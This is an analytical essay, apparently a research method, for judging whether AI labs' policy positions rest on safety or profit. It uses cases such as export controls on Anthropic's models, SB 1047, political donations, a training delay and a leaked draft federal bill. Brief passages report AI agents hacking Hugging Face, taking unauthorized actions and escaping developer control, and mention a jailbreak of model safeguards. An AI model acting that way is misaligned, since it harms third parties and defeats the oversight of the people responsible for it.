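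Anthropic uses "distillation attack" to mean that a lab creates thousands of fraudulent accounts to get round Anthropic's access controls. The researcher also has to compare this with an American company that did the same thing, because one that broke the terms of service using its own paid account would have done something less serious.

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 is more even-handed than *2028*. It would have developers report distillation attacks to a government agency and to each other, and it doesn't mention any country. A reader can next look for a report or lawsuit against an American distiller. If labs detect domestic cases and don't act on them, security or the difficulty of suing abroad probably matters more to them than the copying. If they pursue domestic cases as hard as foreign ones, they are probably protecting their investment as well, and should say so when they lobby.

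Other companies have an interest in the opposite answer. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that the firms' July letter described distillation as a widely used technique and warned policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. The firms preferred targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful copying. A researcher could ask them whether they would still oppose broad restrictions if the copied models were their own.

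### Rivalry as a reason for less regulation

Labs also cite China when they want fewer rules for themselves. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the general idea the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country gives up safety rules that might slow its labs, wins the race, and deals with the risks later. He argues that this depends on three assumptions:

- A country that speeds up will gain a lasting lead.
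- Regulation slows innovation substantially.
- Getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

Abiri disputes all three. He argues against a lasting lead, for example, by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

He found the argument in companies' responses to a 2025 White House request for ideas on an AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030" and wrote that a patchwork of state rules "risks bogging down innovation". Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models".

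Suppose Japan, rather than China, were about to overtake the United States in AI. OpenAI's warning about authoritarian AI would be much weaker, but complying with many state laws would cost just as much. If OpenAI would still want relief from those laws, its request doesn't depend on China. There is some evidence that it would, since OpenAI mainly cited its own safeguards when it asked EU officials for lighter treatment in 2022. Those were different rules, so this suggests only that OpenAI can want lighter regulation for reasons other than China.

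Companies have also used rivalry with China to resist very different policies. Abiri cites the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing. They included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. If an argument against state AI laws works equally well against antitrust enforcement, we can't learn much about AI safety from it.

Some of Abiri's examples are weaker. He quotes Anthropic's warning that a failure to address AI's energy requirements would threaten American leadership, but a lab can want both more power stations and strict safety rules. He also quotes Anthropic's request to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". A researcher should check in the original submission whether those barriers were safety rules for labs or, say, rules on how government agencies buy software.

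Anthropic also uses the race to argue for safety measures. In 2025, ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he could both worry about racing and support export controls, and he said the two "aren't really opposed". *2028* argues more fully that labs feel more pressure to rush when their competitors are close behind, and that a large lead would therefore let them be more cautious.

A lab that wants a lead in order to have time for safety should also want rules that make American labs use that time for safety. Otherwise they might spend the whole lead competing with one another, since a close race between two companies in California creates much the same pressure as a race with a foreign rival. Amodei asks for both in his June 2026 essay, which combines tighter chip controls with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. If a lab asked for the chip controls but opposed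 the testing, its advocacy would fit poorly with its stated reason for wanting a lead.

### The export controls on Anthropic's own models

In June 2026 the US government imposed restrictions on Anthropic similar to those Anthropic wanted it to impose on others. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models.

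The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood the cause to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to such concerns, Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

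The order does badly on the ally test. It treated British and Chinese citizens alike, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. A jailbreak is dangerous because anyone might use it, including Americans, so it is a poor reason to sort users by nationality.

Anthropic barely mentioned this problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) made three other arguments:

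- The jailbreak was narrow, and other public models could find the same software flaws.
- Recalling models for flaws this small would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.
- The government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called for strong regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers". According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

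Anthropic's support for a power to block models was consistent with its opposition to this order. Someone can want police to have search powers and still object to a search without a warrant. The company's framework from the same month lists several possible safeguards against overreach, including consistent treatment of developers with a right to challenge an agency's decisions in court.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic applies the same standard to others. It wanted evidence about its own models before the government restricted them, but it supports a ban on chip sales to China that doesn't depend on evidence about each buyer. The best defence of this difference is that the restrictions have different purposes. Experts can check a reported jailbreak in a few days, but nobody outside China can verify that a Chinese company won't pass its computing power to the army. A researcher could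 ask Anthropic whether a Chinese buyer that accepted continuous inspection should get the kind of review Anthropic wanted for itself.

Anthropic's argument about other models also resembles Huang's about Huawei. Both companies argued that a restriction does little good if people can get the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic tested this and found that other models, including Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the reported results. It can reject Huang's version without contradicting itself if Huawei's chips are too few to replace Nvidia's, but it should change its mind about the controls if Huawei catches up.

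Lobbying disclosures can't show how Anthropic balanced these positions in private. Axios reported that Anthropic's filing for April to June 2026 listed export controls, which could mean the company lobbied for tighter controls on chips, relief from the controls on its own models, or both.

### Good reasons to treat allies differently

A lab can ask for lighter rules for allies without favouritism, because allied governments can often offer protections that make a ban unnecessary. To test whether a lab relies on one of these protections, the researcher can ask whether its proposal would change if an ally lacked that protection or an adversary provided it.

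| Protection | What it allows | Question for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Officials can check who is using the chips | Would you restrict an ally that refused inspections? |
| Courts | Victims can sue copiers, and prosecutors can charge smugglers | Would you ask for less against a country whose courts enforced American judgments? |
| Treaties | Governments can hold their labs to common safety rules | Would you relax the restriction if China signed such a treaty and inspectors confirmed that it complied? |
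| Shared intelligence | Governments can warn each other about theft and misuse | Would you restrict an ally that stopped sharing? |

A lab that relies on inspection should follow the inspection results, even when that means restricting an ally or trading with a rival. If its position depends only on which countries are allies, the protections aren't the reason for it. The reason may be the alliance itself or a commercial interest.

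Draft laws and formal proposals are better evidence than answers to these questions. The researcher should check whether the text sets a condition or just lists countries and, if it lists them, whether a country can join or leave the list. It also helps to check whether the lab named the protection before anyone accused it of favouring allies.

Anthropic's proposals do contain conditions. In 2025 the company wanted Tier 2 countries to get more chips if they had secure data centres and signed agreements to prevent smuggling. Members of Amodei's coalition would have compatible safety standards and closer cooperation between their intelligence agencies, and would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join".

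These conditions should also apply to countries already in the coalition. If a member began using AI to repress its citizens, Amodei's reasoning would require the others to stop sharing chips with it. His essay describes how countries could join, but not who would decide that a member had broken the rules, or how the others would expel it. A researcher could ask Anthropic to explain both, and to name a current American partner that wouldn't qualify.

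## Finding cases where safety and profit point different ways

A lab risks little by answering a hypothetical question, but it might lose money by backing a real law against its own interest. The most useful real cases are divergence cases, in which a lab's safety reasoning favours one position and its commercial interest favours another.

In some cases where safety and profit conflict, the safer policy would cost the lab money. If the lab supports it anyway, safety was probably enough of a reason by itself. In other cases, a policy would make the lab money, but the lab's own safety reasoning counts against it. If the lab asks for that policy, it must have had a reason other than safety.

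### Sorting the record

The researcher makes a table of the policy questions on which the lab has taken a position. One column gives the position its safety reasoning would predict, and another gives the position its commercial interest would predict. It's best if two people fill in the columns separately, without knowing which position the lab took. The researcher then keeps the rows where the columns differ.

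| Position | Safety reasoning predicts | Commercial interest predicts | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic supports SB 53 | Support | Mild support, since it already published a safety framework | No |
| Anthropic wants fewer chips sold to China | Support | Support, since this holds back competitors | No |
| Anthropic opposes weakening AI companies' liability for harm | Oppose weakening it | Favour weakening it | Yes |
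| OpenAI backs a state bill limiting liability for catastrophes | Oppose, unless the bill adds enough protection in return | Support | Yes |
| Anthropic wants a law delaying the use of new models to build better ones | Support | Unclear | Not yet |

The liability rows are useful because the two labs took opposite positions on a similar question. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", a protection most companies would like. The last row is unclear because the delay would slow Anthropic down but might also preserve its lead.

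A lab's commercial interest depends on the time period considered. A serious accident at any lab could bring harsh laws for all of them, so even a lab that cares only about money has a reason to want some safety rules. The researcher should state which period the commercial column covers, and mark a row as unclear if the entry would be different over one year than over ten.

Labs also choose which disputes to join. A lab that speaks up only when it has little to lose will have a flattering record, so the list should include bills the lab said nothing about, even though its reasoning implies it would support them. The list should also include both cases where the lab put safety ahead of profit and cases where it didn't, because collecting only one kind would hide a mixed record. A timeline by The Next Web offers several leads on Anthropic, which weakened its safety pledge, was labeled a supply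 chain risk by the Pentagon, and withheld its most powerful model before releasing it. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't.

### When a cost is informative

Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals something about a person or company because others would find it too difficult or expensive to copy. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree is evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful, because less able people find it harder to get one. It would not be evidence of ability if everyone found it equally easy to get.

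The relevant figure for a lab's sacrifice is its net cost, meaning what the lab gives up minus what it gains in reputation, talent and influence. Suppose a delay costs a lab $100 million in sales. If looking cautious then brings it recruits, customers and political influence worth $120 million, a lab that cared only about money would delay too. If those gains are worth only $60 million, the net cost is $40 million. A lab that cared only about money wouldn't pay that, but one that valued the extra safety at more than $40 million would.

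A lab can gain a lot from acting responsibly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. He sees this as a way to make other labs behave better, since they compete for the same people. It also means a responsible practice can pay for itself. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. To check this, a researcher would need to estimate what the company gained in return each time.

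Supporting a bill also costs a lab less if the bill is unlikely to pass. A law that would cost a lab $100 million but has a 5% chance of passing has an expected cost of $5 million. Axios observed in April 2026 that AI companies can propose sweeping policies "knowing they're unlikely to go anywhere" and still claim to have warned Washington.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab's advocacy depends on its stated safety reason. The lab then takes a position that the researcher would expect from 60% of labs whose advocacy depends on their safety reason and from 20% of other labs. Out of 100 labs of each kind, 60 of the first and 20 of the second would take the position. Advocacy depends on the safety reason in 60 of those 80 labs, so the probability rises from 50% to 75%.

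Now suppose both motives predict the position, so that 90 of 100 labs motivated by safety would take it, and so would 80 of 100 labs motivated by profit. Safety would be the real reason for 90 of those 170 labs, or 53%, which is barely higher than the 50% the researcher started with.

In general, if *p* is the starting probability, *a* is the chance that a lab with a load-bearing safety reason would take the position, and *b* is the chance that another lab would, then:

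New probability = (*p* × *a*) / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

The researcher has to estimate *a* and *b* by judgement, because there are too few labs to measure how often each kind takes such positions, and nobody knows for certain which kind each lab is. The researcher can ask several people for estimates before telling them which lab is involved or what it did. As a guide to *b*, the researcher can count how often companies in other industries back rules that raise their own costs. The researcher should then check how much the result changes with other reasonable estimates.

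| Starting probability | *a* | *b* | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 92% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |

Someone who starts out suspicious of the lab can accept the same evidence and still conclude that the lab's policy position probably doesn't depend on its safety reason. Publishing *a* and *b* lets readers apply their own starting probability.

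The third row may suit Amodei's statement on liability. If Congress had been about to protect AI companies from lawsuits, turning that down would have been expensive, and 0.2 might be a fair guess for *b*. But he made the statement in an essay when there was no such offer, so it put less money at risk. More labs whose positions don't depend on safety reasons would therefore make it.

Adding up many weak pieces of evidence is unreliable. Ten positions at 0.9 and 0.8 would together raise the probability from 50% to 76%, about as much as one good divergence case, but only because of a small gap between two guesses. If both numbers were really 0.85, the ten positions would not change the probability at all. The calculation also assumes that the positions are independent, and a lab's positions often follow from a single decision by its leaders.

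### Labs facing the same bill

Comparing labs' positions on one bill helps estimate *b* because it shows what other companies did in a similar situation. The Future of Life Institute recorded the reasons several labs gave for their positions on California's SB 1047 in 2024.

| Lab | Position | Reason given | How its interests differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Support if amended", then a letter saying the benefits likely outweighed the costs | The amended bill was much better, though the company wasn't certain about it | Sold access to closed models |
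| Google | "Oppose unless amended" | Burdens on developers, less innovation, fragmented rules | Had large businesses besides AI |
| Meta | Registered "concerns" and lobbied against the bill | Overly broad requirements that could hinder innovation | Published its models' weights |
| xAI | Its chief executive, Elon Musk, supported the bill | AI is a potential risk to the public | New to the market; Musk was suing OpenAI |

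The comparison holds the legislature, the year and the political mood constant. The bill's text is only partly constant, because Anthropic's letter was about the softened bill, while an objection from June was about a stricter version.

The labs' businesses also differed. Assessing a model's risks before release is a bigger burden for a company that publishes its models' weights, because it can't withdraw a model or add safeguards later. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to object that didn't apply to Anthropic. Google could easily have afforded to comply, so expense alone doesn't explain its opposition well, though it may have worried that other states would copy the bill.

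Musk supported the bill, though he called it "a tough call," and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. Statements from before he founded xAI in 2023 would show that he didn't adopt this view to help the company. But his support still isn't a clear case of safety and profit pointing different ways, because the bill would also have burdened xAI's competitor OpenAI.

OpenAI is the closest match for Anthropic because it was also a young company that mostly sold access to closed models, but it opposed the bill. Since the two had similar commercial interests, something else probably explains at least part of the difference. That could be concern about safety, but Anthropic had also built its reputation on safety and would have damaged that reputation by opposing the best-known safety bill in the country.

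SB 53 provides a second comparison between Anthropic, which supported it, and Meta, which said after the legislature had passed it that the bill was a step in the right direction despite "areas for improvement". SB 53 is mostly about transparency, so it matters less whether a lab publishes its weights. Both labs were friendlier to this bill than to SB 1047, as we would expect if cost mattered to both. Anthropic was still more supportive than Meta, which is modest evidence that their difference over SB 1047 wasn't only about weights. But Anthropic already published a framework, so complying would add little to its costs, and 0.9 and 0.8 are reasonable guesses for *a* and *b* here.

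### Political donations

Labs and their investors also spend money directly on politics. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July, and said in its second announcement (2026) that neither gift could go towards influencing elections. The February announcement didn't mention this condition.

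Restricting a gift to public education limits its political use less than it seems to, because the gift can free up other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action had other donors and had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei himself gave $1 million to the super PAC network linked to the nonprofit.

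The rival network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million but dropped plans to give another $25 million.

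AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left.

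Campaign Legal Center accuses a few rich companies and individuals on both sides of paying to get the policies they prefer. Anthropic denies that its policies are for its own benefit or meant to hold back smaller developers. A company could make that denial whether or not it was true, so it's better to look at which policies the money promotes.

In February, Public First Action's priorities were transparency, a federal framework, chip export controls, and rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. We would expect Anthropic to support transparency laws and export controls whether it was motivated by profit or safety, so much of this list doesn't help distinguish the two motives.

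The July donation is more informative. By then Anthropic wanted governments to be able to "slow or block" dangerous models, and it knew from the June order against its own models that such a power could cost it money. But the law it wanted would also include a fairer process, which might protect it from a similar order.

Anthropic's $40 million is about eleven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, but a tiny fraction of its valuation of close to $1 trillion. A purely commercial company might well pay that much to influence the rules for its industry.

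The donations to Leading the Future also don't show whether the donors were motivated by profit or conviction. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, so light regulation would probably make them money, but they would also want it if they believed that strict rules do more harm than good. Brockman said he gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". His decision to drop the second gift doesn't show that he had changed his mind about regulation, because it saved him $25 million and he told staff that the group had become a distraction.

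Some OpenAI employees offer a clearer example of safety and profit diverging. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future. Any who owned OpenAI shares stood to gain from lighter rules, but they pledged their own money to the other side. This is evidence about those employees, not about how OpenAI sets its policy.

### Anthropic's training delay

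On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

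The November delay is more informative than the pauses earlier in the year because it didn't follow an incident. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Anthropic paused some of its own training for several weeks after two incidents in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Those measures may have cost more than the November delay, but a lab has to reassure customers and regulators after a public failure, so one motivated by profit would pause too.

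The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that the November delay would slow dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research would continue (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

This estimate covers the benefit to the world, not the cost to Anthropic. A delay could cost a lab a lot of money and still barely slow the field. The two are connected, though, because if research continues and the computers do other useful work, Anthropic may not lose much either. The estimate also doesn't show that the delay failed, since Amodei's main reasons for it were security and alignment. To judge it by those aims, a researcher would have to find out what improved during the six weeks.

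A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Internal schedules from before November would settle this. Without them, the researcher can check whether the next model arrives later than expected from the gaps between earlier releases. Another commenter thought someone would blow the whistle on a fake delay. That makes an outright lie risky, but Anthropic could still describe its normal schedule in a way that suits it.

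Anthropic also stood to gain from the announcement. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Amodei also used the essay announcing the delay to propose legislation, and presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading can't isolate the effect of the delay, but investors evidently didn't see the news as a disaster.

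The disagreement about the delay's net cost is a disagreement about *b*, the probability that a lab would announce such a delay even if its advocacy didn't depend on its safety reasoning. Suppose a researcher starts at 50% that this lab's advocacy does depend on its safety reasoning, and that half of such labs would announce the delay. If the delay was expensive and only 10% of other labs would announce it, the probability rises to 83%. If 30% would, it rises to 63%. If the delay was so cheap, or such good publicity, that half of the other labs would announce it too, the probability stays at 50%. The present evidence doesn't settle *b*, so the researcher should report that whole range.

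The same essay contained a second commitment that may matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström still calls the offer hopelessly small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

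Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, far longer than Anthropic's own. The difference isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a lab that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would delay them all. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. But Anthropic has so far accepted a much smaller burden than it wants the law to impose.

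A better test may come in January. Amodei said Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. If the company hasn't met its security and alignment standard by then and a rival has just released a stronger model, waiting longer would be expensive, and few labs would do it unless safety concerns were driving the decision. Outsiders could recognise that situation only if Anthropic published the standard before January and let its embedded evaluators report whether the company had met it.

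## A full example: Anthropic's draft federal bill

Researchers rarely see the exact wording of what a lab privately asks legislators for. But on 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. AI safety advocates attacked the draft within days, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. The draft is a good example for this procedure because it can be compared with the detailed reasoning Anthropic had published four months earlier and with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress.

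The draft bill caused such an outcry that it is too late to make blind predictions about it. The predictions below rely only on what Anthropic published before the leak, but someone who hadn't heard about the draft might have chosen different ones.

### What Anthropic's reasoning predicts

The main source is the Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, in which Anthropic asked governments to make developers test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Amodei's essays explain the urgency. In June he worried that early government action was at least a year behind the technology. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The September essay deserves less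 weight here because Anthropic may have written the draft bill before he published it.

Anthropic wrote in the framework that "self-assessment is not enough" and recommended published standards for the outside evaluators who check a lab's work. It wanted government or pooled funding so that evaluators wouldn't depend financially on any one lab, and it suggested exploring a licensing system. It also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which labs hire the least demanding evaluator. We would therefore expect the bill to set standards for evaluators and make it hard for labs to pick lenient ones.

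The framework is much less specific about the power to block a model. Anthropic wanted "a way to block or deter" dangerous releases but offered legislators several options. An agency might impose penalties itself or have to sue. Its grounds could include a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator, too little access for the evaluator, or a finding that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The framework therefore predicts some workable power to block models, but not whether the agency would need a court's permission.

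Anthropic also wanted an agency to review, at least once a year, which developers the law covers, and said that agency rulemaking could "potentially play a broader role" in keeping guidance current. The September essay strengthens this prediction, because if AI is speeding up, a law that only Congress can update will soon be out of date.

The clearest prediction is about state law. Anthropic wrote that Congress shouldn't override it without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, the override should be narrow, and courts should resolve doubts in the states' favour. The standard for the federal regime is easier to check than a general promise of strong federal rules, because the framework lists the measures.

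### What the draft would do

The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act and scores the draft against Anthropic's own reasoning, using the earlier scale from +2 (the reasoning requires this) to -2 (the reasoning rules it out). The descriptions of the draft come from *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), except for the liability entry, which comes from Anthropic's reply to its critics.

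| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | They register and certify themselves; labs may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result | They need a government licence | -2 |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, after a petition from the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce | +1 |
| Risk needed to block one | Foreseeable and imminent, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | Imminent and catastrophic | -1 |
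| Updating the rules | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models | An official writes minimum requirements for labs' safety frameworks | -1 |
| State laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Overrides them | Overrides similar laws | -2 |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Removes it | Leaves it in place | -2 |
| Other state laws | Keeps those on child safety, civil rights and liability | Keeps those on child protection, among others | +2 |
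| Security, containment failures and automated research | Stronger duties | Weaker duties | +2 |

The individual rows are more useful than an average, and a few of them need explaining.

The draft is weakest on evaluators. Under a law without standards for evaluators, a lab could turn down a firm offering to spend three months inside the lab for $3 million and hire one offering two weeks for $300,000. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned about this kind of evaluator shopping in June. The rule on fees prevents the crudest kind of corruption, but an evaluator who wants the lab's business next year still has a reason to be lenient. This also weakens other parts of the draft. For example, evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an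 imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but a lenient evaluator would have less to report.

The requirement for a court order is weaker than FRONTIER's equivalent, but it gets +1 because Anthropic had publicly listed it as an option in its framework. The conditions attached to it are harder to defend. Commerce would have to make a detailed case of its own, and the court would decide "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, criticized the draft for not telling the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since Commerce has to prove the danger, but the draft doesn't require it.

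The word "imminent" also matters. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model would give a moderately skilled biologist real help in making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone planning to make one. That may well be a significant risk, which would have been enough under the option in Anthropic's framework, but the lab could argue that it isn't imminent. In the framework, Anthropic mentioned imminence only as a reason for emergency measures before a court ruled. FRONTIER's suspension power also depends on imminent risk, so the draft falls short of Anthropic's reasoning without being clearly weaker than the rival bill.

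Preemption is the clearest inconsistency. The draft lacks several of the framework's stronger measures, including standards for evaluators, so by Anthropic's own test it doesn't justify overriding state laws. Calvin argued that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting frontier models, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, said that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

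The critics paid too little attention to the last row. Hashim says the draft meaningfully improves on FRONTIER in its treatment of companies' security, failures to contain a model, and the risks of automated AI research. A lab that wanted the lightest possible law would have left these provisions out. They might create less work for Anthropic than for its rivals if Anthropic already does much of what they require, so the researcher should find out how much new work the company would have to do.

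### What the critics inferred

Hashim wrote that the draft reads like business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wrote that the blocking clause "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests" (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry", but the objections Hashim reports from him are about its legal effects and don't depend on why Anthropic wrote it.

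Both writers also suggested another motive, fear of how the government might treat Anthropic. Hashim described a company protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. He quoted Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. A company can fear arbitrary government without caring about profit, whereas a profit motive could lead it to resist even fair rules because they are expensive. Either motive could explain much of this draft, which may be why the critics moved so easily between them.

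Hashim's point about timing is good evidence against an innocent explanation. Obernolte and Trahan proposed their first version in June, before a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. By October, he argued, the political mood favoured stronger bills. A negotiator who wants a strict law normally asks for more than they expect to get, but Anthropic offered text weaker in important respects than a bill already before Congress.

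### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He said policymakers had wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill, so the company put its ideas into legislative language and shared the draft with a few congressional offices. He said the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's September essay were too new to have been turned into policy language.

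He then answered the main criticisms. On preemption, he said Anthropic had held since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard could justify it, and that any override should be "scalpel-like". He pointed out that the draft kept state laws on liability, whistleblowers and the protection of children, and that ambiguous wording would be read in the states' favour. He said Anthropic would revise the text to make clearer that states could regulate evaluators' standards and a lab's capacity to shut down a model.

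The revision would narrow the override, but it wouldn't make the federal law stronger, and Anthropic's test requires both. Mowshowitz answered that the draft was "not a 'very strong federal standard'". Leaving evaluators' standards to the states is also odd, since the best safety argument for a national law is that conflicting tests would waste scarce experts' time. Federal standards, which Anthropic recommended in June, would avoid that problem.

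Cimino wanted courts to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as they can act quickly on urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He said the power needed protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz thinks the comparison fails because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He would let the government block the model first and argue in court afterwards. He notes that under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. If Anthropic takes its own comparison seriously, we would expect its next draft to allow similar orders. That would also match the provisional measures in its framework.

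Cimino defended the thresholds by saying that Anthropic had copied them from a California law, SB 53. That is true, and in June Anthropic had recommended using California's definition. But SB 53 is a transparency law, and a threshold that works for deciding what a lab should report may be too high for deciding when the government can step in. For example, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was one of the two things that convinced Amodei that AI development had to slow down. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, so the attack would have fallen far below the threshold. To block such a model, Commerce would have had to persuade a court that something much worse was imminent. Cimino did say it was probably time to look at the thresholds again.

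### Amodei's account in December

Amodei gave his own explanation in a post on 7 December, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about AI legislation but that people now had to judge the company by what it did. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service, summarises the post in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Amodei said the text wasn't a complete bill or even a first draft of one. He took responsibility for the team packaging the language to look like a finished bill and making the preemption clause too broad. He said he hadn't read the text because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reports him saying that Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed.

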